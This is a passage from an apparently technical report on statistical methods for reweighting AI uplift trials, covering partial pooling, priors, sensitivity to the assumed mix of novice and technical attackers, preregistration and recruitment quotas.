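Analysts usually fit these models with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior, a distribution of the values considered plausible before seeing the data. The software produces thousands of plausible sets of values for α, β and the departures. Repeating the last two steps for each set gives thousands of estimates of the attackers' uplift, and the middle 95% of them form a credible interval.

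Sometimes the attacker model omits a characteristic that matters, such as reasoning ability. Gao, Kennedy and Simpson (2021), in *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, handle this with a second model, which predicts how the missing characteristic is distributed in each cell. In their simulations, replacing that distribution with a single predicted value more than doubled the mean squared error of the overall effect. For attackers, the second model would have to be fitted to data from volunteers, so it would assume that attackers reason about as well as volunteers with the same education and skill.

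### Why the effect of AI must vary too

A simpler model leaves out h(x). It lets novices and technical people start from different success rates but assumes that AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. That assumption can make the estimate for attackers badly wrong.

In the invented trial of 400 people, AI raised success from 10% to 28% among novices and from 60% to 65% among technical participants. A model with one AI effect for everyone gives an odds ratio of about 1.8 (ignoring any slight pooling of the baselines). That implies gains of 9 points for novices and 14 for technical participants, which reverses the trial's pattern. If 80% of attackers are novices, the model estimates an average gain of 10.0 points. Weighting each group's observed gain gives 15.4, so the trial's unadjusted average of 11.5 is closer than the model's estimate.

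The reversal arises because a constant odds ratio implies larger percentage-point gains for people whose chance of success starts near 50%. The estimate still changes with the attacker model, so the analyst may think the adjustment is working. But the change comes from the shape of the logistic curve, not from evidence about who benefits from AI.

Kennedy and Gelman therefore recommend letting the treatment interact with the background variables. Their example is a simulated experiment on 300 students from one university, whose mix of gender and degree subject doesn't match the university's. The treatment is meant to reduce anxiety about mathematics, scored from 10 to 50. In the sample, it lowered anxiety by 2.9 points more than the control task. The multilevel model estimated 4.8 points for the whole university, and the true figure was 4.2. The adjustment overshot but more than halved the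 error, though this is only one simulated dataset.

### How much should the cells share?

Kennedy and Gelman describe a continuum. With no pooling, each group's estimate uses only its own data. With complete pooling, every group gets the same estimate. Partial pooling is anything in between, and for a simple case it has a formula:

pooled estimate = w × group's own estimate + (1 − w) × overall mean

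w = (between-group SD)² / [(between-group SD)² + (standard error)²]

The between-group standard deviation (SD) measures how much true uplift varies from group to group, and the standard error measures how noisy each group's estimate is. The model pulls noisier estimates further toward the mean.

Aguirre and colleagues estimated an uplift of 18 points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. This example assumes that each estimate has a standard error of 12 points and that participants are split evenly between the groups, so the overall mean is 11.5 points. If the between-group SD is 5 points, the weight on each group's own estimate, w, is 25/(25 + 144), or about 0.15, and the novice estimate falls from 18 to about 12.5 points. If the SD is 15 points, w is about 0.61 and the novice estimate falls only to about 15.5. The last column of the table again assumes that 80% of attackers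 are novices.

| Between-group SD (points) | Weight on the group's own result | Novice uplift | Technical uplift | Attackers' uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0% | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 15% | 12.5 | 10.5 | 12.1 |
| 15 | 61% | 15.5 | 7.5 | 13.9 |
| No limit (no pooling) | 100% | 18.0 | 5.0 | 15.4 |

The trial results and the attacker model are the same in every row. If a developer planned to add safeguards when attackers' uplift exceeded 13 points (an invented threshold), the assumed spread would determine whether it added them.

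It also affects how certain the result looks. Without pooling, the 95% interval for novices extends about 24 points on either side of the estimate. With a between-group SD of 5 and the overall mean taken as known, it extends about 9. The added precision comes from the assumption that novices can't differ much from everyone else, not from new data.

The user's guide for Stan, a statistical programming language, recommends multilevel models for deciding how much to pool groups, since these models can estimate the spread between groups from the data. That works when there are many groups. With two, the only evidence about the spread is the 13-point gap between them, which has a standard error of about 17 points. A gap that size would be only about 1.3 times as likely if the between-group SD were 5 points as if it were 15. A common shortcut estimates the spread by subtracting the variance expected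 by chance from the observed variance between groups. Here it gives a spread of zero, so the model would pool completely and report 11.5 points for any mix of attackers.

### Choosing the prior

When the data contain so little information about the spread, the prior largely determines its estimate. Even a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible, influences the results. *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning* (2025) tests several priors in simulations where the analyst picks out subgroups after looking at the results. When effects truly varied little, flat priors gave 95% intervals that contained the true effect much less than 95% of the time. A fixed prior that assumed small differences did well in that case but poorly when the differences were large. The best choice was a weakly informative prior on the spread itself, which favors moderate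 values but allows larger ones if the data support them. Its intervals had the right coverage at every level of variation tested.

That simulation can't supply the right prior for an uplift trial, because what counts as a moderate spread depends on the outcome and its scale. On the log-odds scale, σ_h = 0.5 means that the odds ratio is within a factor of 1.6 of the typical one in about two thirds of cells. With σ_h = 2.5, the odds ratio would differ from the typical one by a factor of more than 12 in about a third of cells. Centering the prior on 2.5 means assuming that such large differences between kinds of people are routine, even though the prior's width may make it look cautious.

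Analysts can look for such problems with a prior predictive check, in which they simulate results from the model before fitting it to data and judge whether those results are believable. Kennedy and Gelman use this check, as do Gao and colleagues. For an uplift trial, analysts would draw success rates for each cell, with and without AI, and show them to people who know the task. If AI often raises novices' success rate from 5% to 95% in these draws, or cuts trained people's rate to about zero, the prior is too wide.

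Some models adjust the amount of pooling to the data. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of ways to borrow information in medical studies, describes a calibrated version that pools less when subgroups look different. Another version sorts subgroups into clusters with similar responses and pools only within each cluster. Both need enough data to show whether the subgroups differ, and a trial that can't distinguish a 13-point gap from zero provides little information about that.

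### What Hong and colleagues pooled

Hong and colleagues published a multilevel model of their laboratory trial, but it pools across tasks, not across kinds of people. They added it after the trial because so few participants had finished the individual tasks. The model gives each of the five tasks its own baseline and AI effect, and assumes that these baselines and effects come from common distributions. It also includes a term for each participant's general skill, since someone who does well at one task is likely to do well at others.

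Pooling changed the direction of the main result. In the raw data, the success rate for the three core tasks was 0.79 times as high with AI as without it. The model's estimate of this ratio is 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The raw ratio depends on nine people, whereas the model also uses results from each of the five tasks, and the AI arm did better on four of them.

The researchers then used the model to predict how new participants would do on a hypothetical new task of the same kind. For this "typical" task, AI access multiplies the success rate by an estimated 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and the estimated probability that AI helps is 85.5%. They take the interval's upper limit as evidence that the average effect is probably no more than 2.6-fold.

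This estimate is for new people like the volunteers, not for attackers, because the model draws the new participants' skill from the distribution it learned from the volunteers. The model also has no term that lets the effect of AI on the odds depend on experience or education, so an analyst can't use an attacker model to adjust that effect. An analyst could add cells and an h(x) for each one, but only for the novices whom the trial admitted.

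Hong and colleagues compared four models, with and without pooling across tasks and with and without the participant terms. They scored each model by cross-validation, which tests how well it predicts results left out of the fitting. Adding the participant terms to the pooled model made a large difference, raising its score from −362.7 to −309.0 (higher is better). Pooling across tasks made very little difference when the participant terms were included (−309.0 with pooling, −310.8 without). The four models broadly agreed on the overall effect but differed on individual tasks, so the data supported the overall estimate better than they supported any particular amount of pooling.

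The researchers analyzed partial progress with an ordinal model, which uses the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally far apart. For each task,

log odds of reaching step k or beyond = c(k) + θ × A

where c(k) reflects how hard it is to get that far and θ is the effect of AI. The probability that θ is positive ranged from 80.9% to 96.4% across four tasks. These are separate models for each task, so they share no information with each other.

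A single θ for all the steps means that AI multiplies the odds of reaching an early step and the odds of finishing by the same factor. The cloning task gives a reason to doubt this, because the AI arm was ahead at every monitored step except the last, successful completion, where it was slightly behind. The ordinal model can't represent this reversal, which matters because an attacker who gets nearly to the end has still failed. Anyone who transports this result should let θ vary by cell and check the predicted share who finish against the observed share.

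### What pooling gains and what it hides

An analyst with many cells can hardly proceed without some pooling, because estimates for small subgroups are imprecise and readers tend to make too much of the most extreme ones. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) makes this case for medical trials and cites evidence from pairs of identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict better than standard ones. It distinguishes models that pool over one characteristic at a time from global models, which include all the characteristics together and then average over a population. MRP for attackers needs a global model because attackers differ from volunteers in several ways at once.

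Gao and colleagues measured the gain from MRP in a simulation based on an American study of a program meant to improve school grades. They generated a population of about 2.2 million students and drew 100 trials of around 12,000 each. In a subgroup with about 110 students per trial, ordinary regression had a typical error of 0.109 grade points, compared with 0.034 for MRP. The regression error was almost as large as the true average effect in the whole population, which was 0.126. For the population average, the two methods were almost equally accurate, with errors of 0.013 and 0.011.

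Pooling therefore helps most when an estimate depends on small cells, such as when the attackers resemble only a few of the volunteers. But those simulated trials were nearly representative of the population and had about 80 times as many people as the laboratory trial. Kennedy and Gelman doubt that MRP would gain much from an experiment with about 50 people split between conditions, and they expect estimates for new groups to be either very noisy or strongly dependent on the prior. An uplift trial with 150 participants could have much the same problem if only 30 of them resemble the attackers.

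The objection to pooling is that it moves every cell toward the volunteers' average, which shrinks the differences that make reweighting necessary. An analyst who estimates the attackers' uplift at 12.1 points, close to the trial's 11.5, might conclude that the mix of attackers hardly matters. In the example, the two figures are close because the model shrank a 13-point gap to 2 points.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the true gap between the groups. The next table gives the typical error of the estimate for attackers, combining bias and chance. It again assumes a standard error of 12 points per group and 80% novices among attackers, and the true gaps are invented.

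| True gap between novices and technical people (points) | No pooling | SD of 15 | SD of 5 | Complete pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 13 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 40 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 13.3 | 14.7 |

Any amount of pooling is slightly better than none when the gap is 13 points, but strong pooling adds a third or more to the error when the gap is 40. Moderate pooling adds little error even in the worst case shown, which is a good argument for a prior that allows large differences between the groups. No amount of pooling in the table makes the estimate precise, because most of the error comes from uncertainty about the average effect, which sharing information between the two groups does not reduce.

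Pooling is riskier still for cells with no volunteers. The model estimates their effects from the overall mean and whatever features they share with other cells. In Gao and colleagues' simulation, each trial included around 70 of 11,221 schools, and the researchers used the model to predict the effect in all 11,221. The predictions clustered around the averages for five broad types of school and missed much of the variation between individual schools. Those schools were at least missing by chance, whereas the laboratory trial excluded trained biologists by rule.

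### Checking the model

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis with other priors on the spread, including complete pooling and no pooling, and report the attackers' uplift under each, as in the first table. The amount of pooling matters little if the estimate stays within a point or two, but readers need to know if it ranges from 11.5 to 15.4. Analysts should also show each cell's raw result, number of people and number of successes beside its pooled estimate, so that readers can see which estimates come mainly from other cells.

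Analysts can test the whole procedure on simulated data for which the true uplift is known. The analyst chooses a true uplift for each cell, simulates a trial with the real trial's size and mix of people, fits the model, and compares its estimate for attackers with the correct answer. A few hundred repetitions show the typical error and how often the 95% intervals contain the truth. Some simulations should fit the model's assumptions poorly, such as ones where one group gains 40 points more than another or where AI hinders a group, because a model tested only on data that match its assumptions will look better than it is.

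Such a simulation can show that a model's apparent precision is misleading. Gao and colleagues also tested a flexible method based on decision trees, with its default priors. In the subgroup of 110 students, its typical error was smaller than that of the ordinary regression, but its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 21% of the time, compared with 99% for the intervals from MRP. The default priors pooled too strongly for groups that small.

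Giordano and colleagues developed a further check for models like the one above, which don't produce weights that an analyst can inspect. Their software calculates how much a slight change in each person's outcome would change the final estimate, and treats these sensitivities as weights. The analyst can then see whether the weighted sample resembles the target population.

In the surname survey, MRP's implied weights matched the population well on each characteristic separately, but not on the combination of education and decade of marriage. Raking, a standard method that adjusts weights until the totals for each characteristic match, balanced that combination better, although neither method had adjusted for it directly. Raking was less precise, with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points compared with 1.6 for MRP, because it gave some people weights above 30.

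The same thing could happen in an uplift trial with the combination of training and money, and neither the credible interval nor the size of the pooled effects would reveal it. The analyst should compute the implied weights in each arm and compare the important combinations with the attacker model. If one is badly off, the analyst can add a term for it, but in a small trial the prior will largely determine that term too.

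## How much does the result depend on the attackers assumed?

The methods so far take the mix of attackers as given, so they cannot correct it if it is wrong. Sampling error or a failure of exchangeability can also make a reweighted estimate wrong.

A 95% confidence interval usually covers only sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the trial with new volunteers but kept the same attacker model and assumptions. *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts* (Spini, 2021) therefore proposes publishing a third number beside an estimate and its standard error, to show how much the population would have to change to overturn the finding.

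The next table shows the three problems separately for the running example, where 80% of attackers are novices and the reweighted uplift is 15.4 points. Like the pooling example, it assumes a standard error of 12 points for each skill group.

| Source of uncertainty | What varies | Attackers' uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | The volunteers | −4.0 to 34.8 |
| Mix of attackers | Novice share, from 10% to 90% | 6.3 to 16.7 |
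| Exchangeability | Whether persistence lowers or raises uplift | 10.2 to 20.6 |

The last row reuses the earlier persistence example. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (Asiaee, Pal and Huling, 2026) proves the formula behind it for any unmeasured characteristic that changes the effect linearly.

Only the sampling row is a 95% interval. The other rows give results under different assumptions, with no probabilities assigned to those assumptions. An interval can account for some doubt about exchangeability if the analyst sets a limit on the bias. Huang (2023), in *Towards Credible Causal Inference under Real-World Complications*, uses the bootstrap to produce intervals that allow for both an assumed amount of this bias and sampling error.

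### A grid of attacker mixes

The simplest way to test how much the result depends on the assumed mix of attackers is to repeat the calculation for several attacker models. Medical researchers, who usually have records of their target population, seldom do the equivalent. According to Ling and colleagues, medical researchers' sensitivity analyses have typically varied other choices, such as how to fill in missing data or which characteristics to treat as effect modifiers.

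If p is the share of novices among attackers, the estimates by Aguirre and colleagues for RAND's easiest attack chain give

attackers' uplift = 18p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 13p

Each additional 10% of novices therefore adds 1.3 points.

| Novice share | Uplift (points) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 10.9 | −15.0 to 27.6 |
| 30% | 8.9 | 9.1 | −9.0 to 26.8 |
| 50% | 11.5 | 8.5 | −5.1 to 28.1 |
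| 70% | 14.1 | 9.1 | −3.8 to 32.0 |
| 90% | 16.7 | 10.9 | −4.6 to 38.0 |

The intervals use the assumed standard error of 12 points, not a figure from RAND. An error of that size is plausible because splitting 157 people evenly into four groups would give a standard error of about 11 points if half of them succeeded.

On these assumptions, sampling error is a larger problem than uncertainty about the mix of attackers. Moving from 10% to 90% novices changes the estimate by 10.4 points, while the interval for an even mix is 33 points wide. A larger trial would narrow the interval but not the 10.4-point range. With about ten times as many participants, the two would be equally wide, and beyond that size, information about attackers would help more than additional volunteers.

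The effect of the mix is also less certain than the grid suggests. The slope of 13 points is the gap between the two groups' uplifts, and with these standard errors its 95% interval runs from −20 to +46 points. If the true gap were 46 points, moving from 10% to 90% novices would raise uplift by 37 points, but if it were zero, the mix would have no effect.

### What mix would change the decision?

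An analyst who can't say what share of attackers are novices may still be able to say whether it is high enough to affect a decision. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if attackers' average uplift is above 10 points (an invented threshold). The tipping point is the novice share at which the estimate equals the threshold:

5 + 13p = 10, so p = 5/13 ≈ 38%

The developer now only needs to know whether novices make up more than 38% of attackers. If one expert puts the share at 60% and another at 90%, both estimates support the same decision.

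The tipping point also shows when the definition of "attackers" affects the decision. In the earlier cyber example, novices made up 90% of people with intent, 43% of attempts, and 13% of attempts weighted by harm. The developer would add safeguards under every definition except the one weighted by harm.

Sometimes there is no tipping point. If the threshold were 4 points or 20, no mix of these two groups could change the decision. *Sensitivity analysis for transportability in multi-study, multi-outcome settings* (2023) suggests trying a wide grid of values for the bias and finding where the confidence interval starts to include zero. The same search over mixes would find no such point here, because the interval includes zero for every mix in the table.

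Tipping points have sampling error too. If the novices' true uplift were 12 points instead of 18, only half a standard error lower, the tipping point would rise from 38% to 71%. If it were 9 points, no mix would reach the threshold. Spini recommends focusing mainly on the lower confidence limit for the size of change that would overturn a finding, because overestimating that size makes the finding look more robust than it is.

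With more than two cells, many mixes can produce the same average. Spini looks for the one closest to the study's population, measuring distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how hard it is to tell two distributions apart from data. In one example, a policy has an effect of 1 on people with high incomes (20% of the study), 2 on those with middle incomes (20%) and 3 on those with low incomes (60%), so the average effect is 2.4. The closest population with an average of 1.8 has 49% high, 22% middle and 29% low incomes. Any population closer to the study than this one has an average above 1.8.

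The solution gives each person a weight proportional to exp(−λ × effect), the same form as in entropy balancing. Here, the computer searches for the λ at which the weighted average effect equals the threshold.

A distance in these units is hard to interpret without a familiar comparison. For the Oregon health insurance experiment, Spini compares the distance that would overturn a finding with the distances between Oregon's participants and the populations of other states. For an uplift trial, the analyst could compare the tipping distance with the distance from the trial to each of several attacker models. A model beyond the tipping distance won't necessarily change the decision, because the distance doesn't indicate whether uplift is higher or lower than in the trial. For example, a population with 90% novices is far from an evenly split trial, but its uplift is higher.

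*Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020) offers a measure that is easier to picture, the worst average effect in any subpopulation that makes up at least a chosen share of the study. If RAND's participants were evenly split by skill, removing 19% of them, all novices, would lower the estimated uplift to 10 points. Estimated uplift would therefore stay above 10 points in every subpopulation with more than 81% of the participants.

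### Putting probabilities on the mix

A grid treats a 10% novice share and a 50% share alike, even if the analyst thinks one is much more likely. The alternative is to give the mix a probability distribution and simulate the result:

1. Draw a mix of attackers from the assumed distribution.
2. Draw an uplift for each cell, to represent sampling error.
3. If exchangeability is in doubt, draw a value for the bias δ in each cell and subtract it from that cell's uplift.
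4. Average the cells' uplifts by the shares in the mix.

Repeating these steps many thousands of times gives a distribution of attackers' uplift.

The table shows the standard deviation of the result for trials of different sizes, assuming the novice share is equally likely to be anywhere from 10% to 90% and ignoring δ. The last column is the share of the variance that learning the true mix would remove on average.

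| Participants | Mix known to be even | Mix uncertain | Variance due to the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 157 | 8.5 points | 9.8 points | 9% |
| 1,570 | 2.7 points | 4.2 points | 51% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 points | 100% |

For the smallest trial, the probability that uplift is above the 10-point threshold is 56%. It would be 37% if the analyst knew that 10% of attackers were novices, and 73% if the share were 90%. Reporting only the 56% would hide how much the result depends on the mix of attackers, so the grid is still useful alongside the simulation.

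When there are many cells, it helps to randomly draw the number of attackers of each kind and calculate the shares from those numbers. Suppose the best guess is equal numbers of novice and technical attackers, but each number could be three times higher or lower. If the two vary independently, the novice share could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they rise and fall by the same factor, for instance because both depend on how common violent extremism is, the novice share stays at 50%. The analyst therefore has to decide which uncertainties the groups share.

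More novices may try to attack if AI helps them far more than it helps technical people, so the novice share may also be correlated with the gap in uplift between the two groups. If they are uncorrelated, uncertainty about the novice share widens the distribution of the result without changing its average. In this example, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the average by about 2 points.

Righetti ran 100,000 simulations to carry uncertainty through the GovAI model. The 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic was 0.02% to 1.40% without AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it. Righetti attributes the wide ranges in the model without AI partly to uncertainty about how many biologists with doctorates would attempt an attack. That number also affects the mix of attackers, so anyone using the model to reweight a trial should draw a new value for it in each run instead of using only its central value.

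### When experts disagree

The distribution for the mix of attackers often comes from several experts, and combining their answers can hide their disagreement. Suppose one expert is 90% confident that novices make up 10% to 20% of attackers, and another is 90% confident that they make up 80% to 90%. Averaging the lower limits and the upper limits gives a range of 45% to 55%, which is no wider than either expert's range and excludes every value that either considers likely. The corresponding uplift is 10.9 to 12.2 points, all above the developer's threshold, although the first expert's range implies an uplift of only 6.3 to 7.6 points.

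The eleven reviewers of the GovAI model each gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every factor, and some of these ranges didn't overlap. Righetti took the median of the 5th percentiles and the median of the 95th percentiles within each group of reviewers, and also plotted each reviewer's range. From the medians alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the reviewers agreed on a range or were split between high and low estimates, with the medians in between.

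Another way to pool experts is to pick one at random in each simulated run and draw from that person's distribution. In the example, half the runs would have 10% to 20% novices, and the other half 80% to 90%. This preserves both opinions, but the average uplift is still 11.5 points, which neither expert believes.

Experts can resolve some disagreements through discussion before their estimates are pooled. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used a Delphi study, a method in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. Righetti's reviewers could also update their estimates after seeing a summary of the others' results and reasons. Seeing other people's answers helps when someone has misread a question, but it can push people toward the majority view.

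Pooling experts' estimates makes most sense when they are estimating the same quantity from incomplete evidence. If one expert describes people with intent and another describes attempts, their average describes neither. An average also represents neither view when experts hold opposing theories, as Righetti's reviewers did about technical training and violent extremism. The analyst should then report a separate uplift for each view, and can add a pooled figure for a decision-maker who needs one number.

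If the likelihood of attempting an attack were higher by the same factor in every group, there would be more attackers, but the mix, and therefore the reweighted estimate, would stay the same. The median superforecaster in Righetti's survey gave somewhat higher likelihoods than Righetti for all three groups, but the factor varied and was about three for STEM graduates, so using those figures would change the mix somewhat.

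### The worst mix within a given distance

An analyst who doesn't trust any particular attacker model can instead calculate the largest average uplift possible for any mix of attackers within a certain distance of the trial sample. The variance of the weights, ρ, is a convenient measure of that distance. It is zero when attackers have the same mix as the volunteers and grows as the two populations become less alike.

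Let w be a participant's weight, u the uplift in their cell, and ū the average uplift in the trial. The weights average 1, so

attackers' average uplift = average of (w × u) = ū + average of (w − 1)(u − ū)

The last term is the covariance between the weights and the cell uplifts, which equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weights is √ρ, and a correlation can't be more than 1. The largest possible average is therefore

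largest average uplift = ū + √ρ × (standard deviation of the cell uplifts)

where the standard deviation counts each cell by its share of the trial. The mix that reaches this maximum has weights that rise in a straight line with uplift:

w = 1 + √ρ × (u − ū) / (standard deviation of the cell uplifts)

Replacing the plus signs with minus signs gives the smallest average. *Computing lower expectations with respect to total variation distance and chi-squared divergence* (De Bock, 2026) proves an exact formula for this minimum that also holds when the straight line would make some weights negative.

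Because the weights average 1, ρ is also the square of their coefficient of variation. The effective sample size is therefore n/(1 + ρ), so the same number shows how far the average could move and how much precision the trial would lose. If RAND's sample were evenly split, the average would be 11.5 points and the standard deviation of the two cell uplifts would be 6.5:

| ρ | Smallest average | Largest average | Novice share at the largest | Effective sample size |
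|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 50% | 157 |
| 0.04 | 10.2 | 12.8 | 60% | 151 |
| 0.36 | 7.6 | 15.4 | 80% | 115 |
| 0.64 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 90% | 96 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 100% | 79 |

With two cells, the formula gives the same information as the earlier grid. It is more useful with many cells, because it covers every mix within the distance without the analyst having to list them.

The simple formula is inexact when it would require a negative weight. Suppose three equally large cells have uplifts of 0, 10 and 20 points. With ρ = 0.24, the weights are 0.4, 1 and 1.6, and the largest average is 14 points. With ρ = 1, the formula gives 18.2 points, but the cell with no uplift would need a weight of −0.22. De Bock's solution sets that weight to zero and recalculates the others, which gives 17.9 points. The simple formula is too high here, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024),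 a review of methods for making decisions that perform well under the worst of a set of possible distributions, shows that it is always an upper bound.

Noisy cell estimates are a bigger practical problem. Sampling error makes estimated uplifts vary more than the true ones, and the worst-case mix gives the most weight to the cells that look most extreme. Even if novices and technical people gained equally, two estimates with standard errors of 12 points would differ by 13.5 points on average, slightly more than RAND's gap. Partially pooled estimates are safer, though they understate the differences between cells if the model pools too much.

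The analyst also has to choose ρ. One option is to calculate it for several plausible attacker models and use the largest value. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, an attacker model with 20% undergraduates has a ρ of about 2.4. Another option is to allow any mix that leaves at least half of the sample size, which limits ρ to at most 1. This keeps the estimate reasonably precise, but there is no reason to expect attackers to resemble volunteers that closely. No value of ρ accounts for attackers from cells with no volunteers.

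### Choosing the attackers after seeing the results

Someone who already knows RAND's two cell effects can produce any uplift from 5 to 18 points by adjusting the assumed mix of attackers. A developer who wants to release a model can argue that the serious threat comes from trained people, and a critic can argue that novices are far more numerous. Both arguments are reasonable, so readers can't tell whether someone chose the attacker model to get the result they wanted.

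Reporting the highest estimate can distort the result even if every candidate model of the attacker population is defensible. Suppose novices and technical people gain equally from AI, so the mix doesn't affect the true uplift. An analyst calculates uplift for populations with 10% and 90% novices and reports the higher figure. If each group's uplift estimate has a standard error of 12 points, the reported figure will be too high by 5.4 points on average.

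One remedy is preregistration, in which the researchers publish their attacker model before they see the results, or at least before they know who was in which arm. In the registration, they should state whether "attackers" means people, attempts or expected harm, define the cells, and give each cell's share with the evidence for it. They should also set the rules for merging cells, capping weights and combining experts' estimates, and any decision threshold. If several attacker models are plausible, the researchers can register all of them and commit to reporting the result under each.

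People who reweight a published trial can't register their attacker model before the results are known. They can instead ask someone who hasn't seen the cell effects to specify the attackers, or use an attacker model that others published earlier for a different purpose. An agency whose model relies on secret intelligence could leave a sealed copy of it with an independent body before the trial ends.

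Preregistration prevents an analyst from choosing the attackers to fit the result, but the attacker model may still be inaccurate or go out of date. Jeong and Namkoong warn that a target population chosen at the time of analysis may not cover later changes. In their example, Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, had an estimated effect on doctor visits in 2009 that no longer held in later years, after the population had changed. If new evidence about attackers arrives during an uplift trial, the researchers should report the registered analysis first, then add an updated one and explain what changed.

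A registered attacker model can also be reused for later trials. Later tests by Sperisen and colleagues showed that RAND's cell effects are already out of date, but if the next trial uses the same cells, analysts can apply the same registered mix to its results. Any change in the estimate would then come from the trials, not from a new choice of attackers.

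## Whom should a trial recruit if its results will be reweighted?

If researchers register an attacker model before a trial, they can also use it to plan recruitment. When the volunteers already have the attackers' mix of skills, every weight is close to one and reweighting reduces precision only slightly. Most uplift teams instead recruit whoever they can reach and leave the mismatch to be corrected in the analysis.

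### Setting quotas

In stratified recruitment, the organizers choose the mix of participants in advance. They pick a few likely effect modifiers, such as programming skill, and divide people into strata that correspond to the cells of the attacker model. They set a quota for each stratum, recruit until the quota is met, and then randomly assign half of the people in each stratum to AI access.

*Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments* (Cytrynbaum, 2021) quotes similar advice from J-PAL, a research center that runs experiments on poverty, and shows mathematically that recruitment strata work best when they use the few characteristics that best predict differences in the effect. A characteristic that predicts success but not uplift is less useful here. Trials so far provide little evidence about what modifies uplift, so organizers have to rely partly on judgment. Given what Sperisen and colleagues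 showed AI agents can do, stratifying by the ability to install and run one may be more useful than stratifying by hacking skill.

Many experiments stratify only when they randomize participants, not when they recruit them. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) gives an example with 100 participants, 40 of one kind and 60 of another. Stratified randomization puts 20 of the first kind and 30 of the second in each arm. This prevents chance imbalances between the arms, but the trial is still 40% one kind and 60% the other, even if the modeled attackers have a different mix.

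Hong and colleagues stratified their randomization by morning or afternoon attendance, solely to ensure enough laboratory space. This didn't change who was in the trial. It also didn't balance education between the arms, since 15 of the 22 known graduates were assigned to the AI arm, whereas stratifying by education would have put 11 in each. Some practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stratify by experience with AI, which makes the arms more comparable but doesn't make the participants more like attackers.

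Researchers can stratify both the selection of participants and their assignment to treatment. Cytrynbaum describes an American study of cash payments that had 14,573 eligible volunteers. The researchers drew a stratified sample of 3,000, sorted them into groups of three similar people, and randomly chose one person in each group to receive $1,000 a month. Uplift trials seldom have so many applicants, so researchers would usually accept volunteers until each stratum's quota was full. Quotas improve precision and coverage, but they don't make exchangeability more certain, because the volunteers in a stratum may still differ from the attackers in it.

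### How large should each stratum be?

Let stratum k contain nₖ participants, half of them in each arm, and let qₖ be its share of attackers. Let σₖ be the standard deviation of its outcomes (if the arms differ, σₖ² is the average of their variances). The estimated uplift in the stratum then has a variance of 4σₖ²/nₖ, and the attackers' average uplift has

variance = sum over strata of 4qₖ²σₖ² / nₖ

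One more person in stratum k lowers this variance by about 4qₖ²σₖ²/nₖ². If that gain were larger in one stratum than in another, the organizers could improve the trial by moving a place between them. At the best allocation the gains are equal, which means that qₖσₖ/nₖ is the same everywhere. Each stratum's size is therefore proportional to its share of attackers times its standard deviation:

nₖ = total participants × qₖσₖ / (sum of qσ over all strata)

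Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Target-Weighted Neyman Allocation*, credit a general version of this rule to Shi and Lin.

The next table applies the rule to a trial of 150 people, assuming 80% of attackers are novices. It uses the success rates from the earlier invented trial, where AI raised success from 10% to 28% among novices and from 60% to 65% among technical participants. The convenience sample comes from an imaginary team that advertised mainly to computer science students.

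| Recruitment | Novices | Technical participants | Standard error of attackers' uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | 30 | 120 | 11.3 |
| Equal groups | 75 | 75 | 7.4 |
| Same mix as attackers | 120 | 30 | 6.6 |
| Best allocation | 114 | 36 | 6.6 |

The convenience sample would need about 440 people to match the precision of the best allocation. But recruiting people in the same proportions as the modeled attackers gives almost the same precision as the formula, so organizers who know little about the standard deviations can do that instead.

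The standard deviations matter more when some strata succeed much more often than others, since pass-or-fail outcomes vary most at a success rate of 50%. Suppose 80% of attackers succeed 2% of the time, the other 20% succeed half of the time, and AI changes these rates little. The standard deviations are then 0.14 and 0.5, and the best allocation of 150 places gives 79 to the less capable group and 71 to the more capable one. The more capable group fills almost half of the trial, though it makes up a fifth of attackers. The organizers therefore have to identify the more capable participants with a test before the trial begins, and the analyst has to give each of them a weight of about 0.4.

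Oversampling of this kind depends on guessing the success rates correctly. Hong and colleagues planned for far more successes than they saw. Even the success rates predicted by experts and superforecasters in a companion survey, 12% without AI and 27% with it, were too high. In cell culture, however, far more people succeeded without AI than the team had expected.

A pilot can replace some of the guesswork. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) considers the related problem of how to split participants between arms. The best split puts more people in the arm with more variable outcomes, but researchers must estimate that variability from the pilot. For the novices in the table, the best split would put 60% in the AI arm. An even split is good enough here, since the best split would reduce the variance of the estimate for their stratum by only about 4%.

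Estimates from a small pilot can also be misleading. If 5% of a stratum would succeed, there is a 60% chance that none of ten pilot participants will. In that case, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the formula gives that stratum no places. Dang and colleagues guard against this by setting a minimum size for every group and, in one version, pulling each group's estimated variability toward a common value.

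### Comparing groups takes more people

Suppose a trial of N people has two equal groups, and outcomes have the same standard deviation σ everywhere. The overall uplift has a variance of 4σ²/N. Each group contains only half of the people, so its own uplift has a variance of 8σ²/N. The variances add when the analyst subtracts one group's uplift from the other's:

variance of the difference = 8σ²/N + 8σ²/N = 16σ²/N

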